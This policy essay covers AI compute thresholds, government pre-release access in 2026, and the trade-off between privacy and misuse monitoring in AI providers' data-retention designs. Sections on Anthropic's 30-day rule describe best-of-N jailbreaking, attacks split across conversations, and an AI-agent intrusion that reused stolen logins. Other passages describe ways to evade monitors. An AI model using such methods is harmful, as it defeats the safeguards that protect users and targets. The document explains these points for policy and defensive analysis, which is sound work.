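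Some American rules apply to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that threshold, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Few organisations can afford that many, and they can't easily hide the building that houses them or its power supply. A report on the training run need not contain anything about private individuals, whereas monitoring everyone who uses AI would mean reading the conversations of more than a billion people.

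The separation isn't complete, because companies also use data centres to run finished models for customers. An inspector who could see everything the chips were processing could read users' conversations, so a rule should limit inspectors to the facts they need.

This approach could stop working as training takes less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the training run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,300 in three years and fewer than 60 in six, even without better chips. A government that wanted to keep watching for the same capability would have to inspect universities and small businesses, and eventually perhaps private homes.

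A fixed threshold for training compute has already missed a strong model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold in EU law. A fixed threshold can also cover more developers as they spend more. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

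Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown have pointed out that cheaper training also benefits the companies with the most chips, so these companies will often discover a dangerous capability first. Watching them could give everyone else time to prepare defences before the capability becomes cheap. But this monitoring can't permanently stop others from getting the capability, especially once a developer has published a model's weights.

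### What each rule reveals

The last column of this table lists possible misuses, not known ones.

| Measure | What the watcher sees | Who sees it | What else it could be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Computing power, safety tests, security | A government office | Helping a favoured competitor |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, payment details, internet addresses | The cloud company, and the government on request | Finding who runs a critical website |
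| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | The chipmaker or exporter, then the government | Mapping another country's data centres |
| US access before release | The unreleased model | The NSA and other agencies | Hacking, or pressure on the developer |
| EU inspections | Documents, the model, possibly its source code | The European Commission and its experts | Favouring European companies |

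In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Customer checks would affect more private individuals than other oversight measures would. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Most foreign customers rent a little space for a website or an app. Checking only those who rent thousands of chips would reveal much less about ordinary people, although a developer might then split its work among several accounts.

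Location checks are meant to catch smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exporters to build them into advanced chips. One method times how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This reveals almost nothing about who is using the chip. But foreign buyers may fear that a company that can locate their chips could also disable them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", which the company denied having.

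The EU has the most extensive formal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers over a few companies, but the law is public and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

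### Has American access become licensing?

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models the arrangement covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

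Some early critics thought the order was too weak. Congressman Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) regretted that the arrangement wasn't mandatory.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, and the public lost access altogether until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8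 July. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

People with very different politics call this licensing, including the liberal Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary system of licensing or prior approval.

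The case against that description rests mainly on the order's text and OpenAI's agreement to the delay. The White House says it works "hand-in-hand" with industry. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without congressional authority, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. But the Commerce Department didn't need a new permit rule to make Anthropic withdraw its models, because it could use export controls. OpenAI agreed to its delay two weeks after seeing that happen.

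In both cases a leading company couldn't offer its model to the public until the government allowed it, which is the main effect of a licence. Two cases in one summer don't prove that every company now needs permission. Few companies would want to test this by releasing a covered model against the government's wishes, but if one did and went unpunished, it would show that permission isn't required.

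The public can't check the rules because the government hasn't published them. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said in August the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose who had seen it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

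The government's power here comes mainly from being able to delay a release, and it would have that power even if its tests were perfectly accurate. A delay can cost a company a lot of money, so the James Madison Institute warns that officials could extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election. Neither has shown that its scenario has happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic was partly retaliation for the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but officials also had a plausible security reason, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking.

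Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections. A government may need to act within hours if a model is dangerous, so Congress could let officials impose a short ban immediately and require them to justify it to a judge within days.

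These safeguards would protect companies from the government, but they wouldn't let outsiders see the government's own AI projects. The EU's law exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the state had the most powerful models, inspecting private data centres would miss the greatest concentration of power.

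## Can monitoring improve without putting more data in one place?

A regulator can count the chips in a data centre without reading anyone's messages. An AI company looking for misuse has a harder task, because most of the evidence is in the messages. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether they needed to keep their business customers' conversations to search them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

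Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, meaning that the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Each failed attempt might look like a single odd question, but if each version had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

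Attackers can also spread their work across different tasks. In an OpenAI manager's example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what security tools can detect. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

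Anthropic's staff can open a stored conversation only if it has been flagged for possible serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do this, using tools that block copying and downloading, and a log they can't alter records every access. The company deletes everything else after 30 days, unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or must keep it by law. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

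Many customers still objected. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Microsoft feared a flag could expose its own and its customers' secrets to a rival. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. Other customers work under rules about who may read legal advice or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many of them wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. A tamper-proof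 log doesn't meet that objection, because the reviewer would still be an outsider.

### Leaving the conversations with the customer

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the customer stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems then examine related conversations together. If they find a worrying pattern, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI decides whether to act against the customer, who can appeal and choose whether to share the conversations as evidence.

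Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, and had launched a public beta by late November. The customer keeps its conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of these conversations. When they detect a threat, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to investigate. It contains no prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company runs the monitoring if the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service.

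| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, with a customer option for some | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity of alerts | No conversations |
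| Who investigates a flag | Approved reviewers | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert | The customer |

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor without data retention until the new system was ready, although in August it had called retention "essential" for stopping sophisticated attacks. It may have judged these customers to be low risk, but it also had a commercial reason. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

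Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read that customer's flagged conversations. Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged content also applies under zero retention, but its documentation doesn't explain how the rule applies to conversations held in a customer's own account.

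Even without exceptions, a company's software has to read a conversation to search it, so a customer who holds the key must let the software use that key. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter standard, under which only the sender and recipient can learn anything about a message, including whether it contains a particular word, so an alert labelled "cyberattack" would break it. Zero data retention is a weaker promise about what a company stores and what its staff can read.

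The two designs also suit different kinds of attacker. Alerting a bank works well when a thief is using its stolen password, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows who should be logged in. If the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI can deal with that case because it receives an alert too, but it can't tell from a category and a severity score whether someone is breaking into a network or testing its defences with the owner's permission. A wrongly accused customer may have to give up its privacy to clear itself. Anthropic also has some view of a malicious customer, because it keeps the results of its ordinary safety checks even under zero retention.

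Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He thinks OpenAI's design is feasible and the hard part is verifying it. Anthropic published a white paper on its June rule, and OpenAI's documentation refers customers to one on Private Safety Processing. But a company's account of its own design can't establish how many attacks the system catches. By early September, neither company had published an independent audit. Four outside groups, including METR, began evaluating OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

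An auditor could stage attacks from test accounts to measure how often the software catches them, without reading any real customer's messages. If it caught 90 of 100 staged attacks, its true detection rate for attacks like those would probably be between about 83% and 94%. Customers could report how many of their alerts were false alarms.

### Revealing an answer without the records

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out the general idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). People usually share too much because facts come bundled, and because they can't control a record once someone else has a copy. Under structured transparency, the recipient gets only the answer to an agreed question. An airport sniffer dog, for example, can reveal that a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else the owner packed.

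Trask and his colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, and output privacy stops them from inferring more from the answer than they should. Input verification shows that the information is genuine, and output verification shows that the computer did the agreed calculation. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement.

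The 2026 designs focus mostly on the two kinds of privacy, but the other parts are harder. A dishonest customer might delete incriminating conversations from its own storage before the software reads them, so the AI company needs a way to detect gaps. The customer needs to know that the software searches only for what the company said it would. If the company can change the search whenever it likes, it still controls the system even though it holds no data.

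Several methods can help with parts of this, and some, such as deleting records sooner, are simple enough for any operator to use now. Flock Safety, the number-plate camera company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Short retention protects much better against a quick theft than against a long intrusion. A thief who copies everything in one night gets 30 days of records under a 30-day limit and seven under a seven-day limit. An intruder who stays hidden for 200 days can also copy new records as they arrive, and gets 230 days' worth under the longer limit and 207 under the shorter one.

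An operator can also keep names in one database and activities in another, and require two people to approve any attempt to join them. The operator can enforce this with encryption by splitting a key among three people, at least two of whom must cooperate to use it. If each had a 5% chance of giving in to an improper demand, and they decided independently, the chance that at least two would give in would be about 0.7%. The protection mostly disappears if all three answer to the same boss.

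Summaries can sometimes replace the records. Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues described one such system, Anthropic's Clio, in 2024. Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In Anthropic's own test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

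Clio's privacy protection depends on hiding small groups, so it is poorly suited to finding a lone attacker and works best for misuse that involves many similar conversations. To shut down the spam network, Anthropic also had to trace a group of conversations back to particular accounts, so someone must be able to undo part of the anonymity.

Encrypted computation lets people calculate with data they can't see. Suppose three companies want to know how many attacks they suffered in total, but none wants to reveal its own number. A company with 50 attacks splits that figure into three random parts, such as 20, 75 and −45, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two companies do the same, and each company adds up the parts it holds. The sum of the three subtotals is the total number of attacks. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the gap between men's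 and women's pay.

Such methods work well for sums and for checking whether two lists share an entry. But judging whether a long conversation is part of a cyberattack takes a large language model, and running one on data that stays encrypted requires far too much computing power for billions of messages.

Confidential computing is more practical. A chip isolates a program and its data, even from the owner of the machine, and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the program. The customer releases the key to the data only if the fingerprint matches a version that someone has inspected, but still has to trust the chipmaker. Apple has run AI requests from its phones on a system like this since 2024. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists software updates and appeals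 among the unsolved problems. Every update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the program again.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that could detect known images of child sexual abuse while revealing almost nothing about other photographs. Before an iPhone uploaded a picture to iCloud storage, it would compute a code from the picture and compare it with codes for known abuse images. The result would be encrypted so that it couldn't be read on the phone, and Apple could read it only once the account had about 30 matches. Apple's reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures and report the owner if they confirmed the abuse.

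The threshold was a strong defence against false alarms. Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Researchers soon produced different pictures with the same code, but someone trying to frame a stranger would have needed to place dozens of such pictures in the victim's account and then get past the reviewers.

The critics' main objection was that the phone would match whatever was on the list, so a government could demand that the list include codes for protest posters or banned cartoons. Eliminating false alarms would not have removed this risk. Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that software on people's own devices makes such a change easy to make and hard for outsiders to notice. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer built a similar system at Princeton, came to share this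 worry, and publicly warned against using their system.

Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would include only images listed by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so no single country could add a picture. This was a safeguard against secret tampering, but a much weaker one against an open law requiring Apple to use another list in a country where it wanted to keep selling phones. Apple paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022, so some abusers it might have caught will have gone undetected.

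The AI companies' systems raise the same problem. Conversations may sit in hundreds of separate accounts, but one supplier's software can search them all. If a government persuaded the supplier to add "contact with journalists" to the list of threats, it wouldn't need to collect the conversations in one place first. Spreading out the data therefore protects much better against theft than against a new search.

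Better privacy can also lead to more monitoring. Anthropic's new system brings searches across conversations to customers who would previously have refused them, and one customer told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. As with more accurate cameras, wider use can increase the total harm even if each person is harmed less. If a privacy measure cuts the harm to each person by 90% but leads to 20 times as many people being monitored, the total harm doubles. The wider monitoring may still be worthwhile, especially if it stops serious attacks.

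### What law and outsiders have to supply

Software can enforce a rule about who may search for what, but somebody has to choose the rule. West Germany's Constitutional Court addressed that choice in its census judgment of 15 December 1983. The government had planned to ask every household about its members, home and jobs. Local authorities could have used the answers to correct their population registers, and other officials could have received some of the data for their own work. Many people threatened to boycott the census, and the court suspended it.

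The court accepted that the state could hold a census, but struck down the plan to correct the registers and some of the rules on passing data to other authorities. It held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning they can generally decide who uses their personal data and for what. A law that overrides this right must state clearly what the data will be used for, and officials must keep to that use. The court also reasoned that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away. The census went ahead in 1987 under a new law.

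The court deliberately accepted more errors in the registers by keeping them separate from the census. Census answers would have corrected mistakes in the registers, where a wrong address can make someone lose a benefit or a vote. But residents who feared that the registry office would read their answers had a reason to lie, which would have made the census less accurate.

Warrants add a check on each search because an official must persuade a judge that there is good reason to look at particular records. But an order to name everyone who typed a certain question still requires searching all users' records. Judges can also increase the amount of stored data. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because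 it had not stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has explained whether a similar order could reach logs on a customer's own servers.

An outside auditor can check whether an operator follows its own rules. The auditor should be able to see the full list of things the software looks for, every change to that list, and the log of who opened which records. The auditor also needs the right to publish its findings, since an operator can ignore a private report.

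Someone should also have the power to switch the system off and delete what it holds. Encryption makes deletion easier than it was with paper, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any that a thief or an occupying army has already taken. This fails if anyone has saved an unencrypted copy or a spare key.

### What would survive a hostile government?

Legal limits are the easiest for a hostile government to remove. It can repeal restrictions on how data may be used, much as the US Congress suspended census confidentiality within months of Pearl Harbor, and it can replace judges who refuse warrants. The limits still delay such a government, and they give unwilling officials a lawful reason to refuse.

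Auditors can keep working longer if they are based in another country and can publish there. They can warn people about a new search, but they can't stop it. Splitting a key among holders in several countries gives stronger protection, because no single government can order all of them to cooperate. A government could still threaten the holders' relatives or make the company re-encrypt its data with a new key. Confidential computing would help reveal a secret change to the software, but it wouldn't stop a government from changing the search openly.

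Deletion is the protection most likely to survive a takeover, though it covers only past records. A government that takes power in March can order a company to keep everything from then on, but it can't read conversations that the company irretrievably deleted in February. Deletion has to be routine, because an operator that waits for a coup may find soldiers already in the building, or may decide that the new government is acceptable and keep the records.
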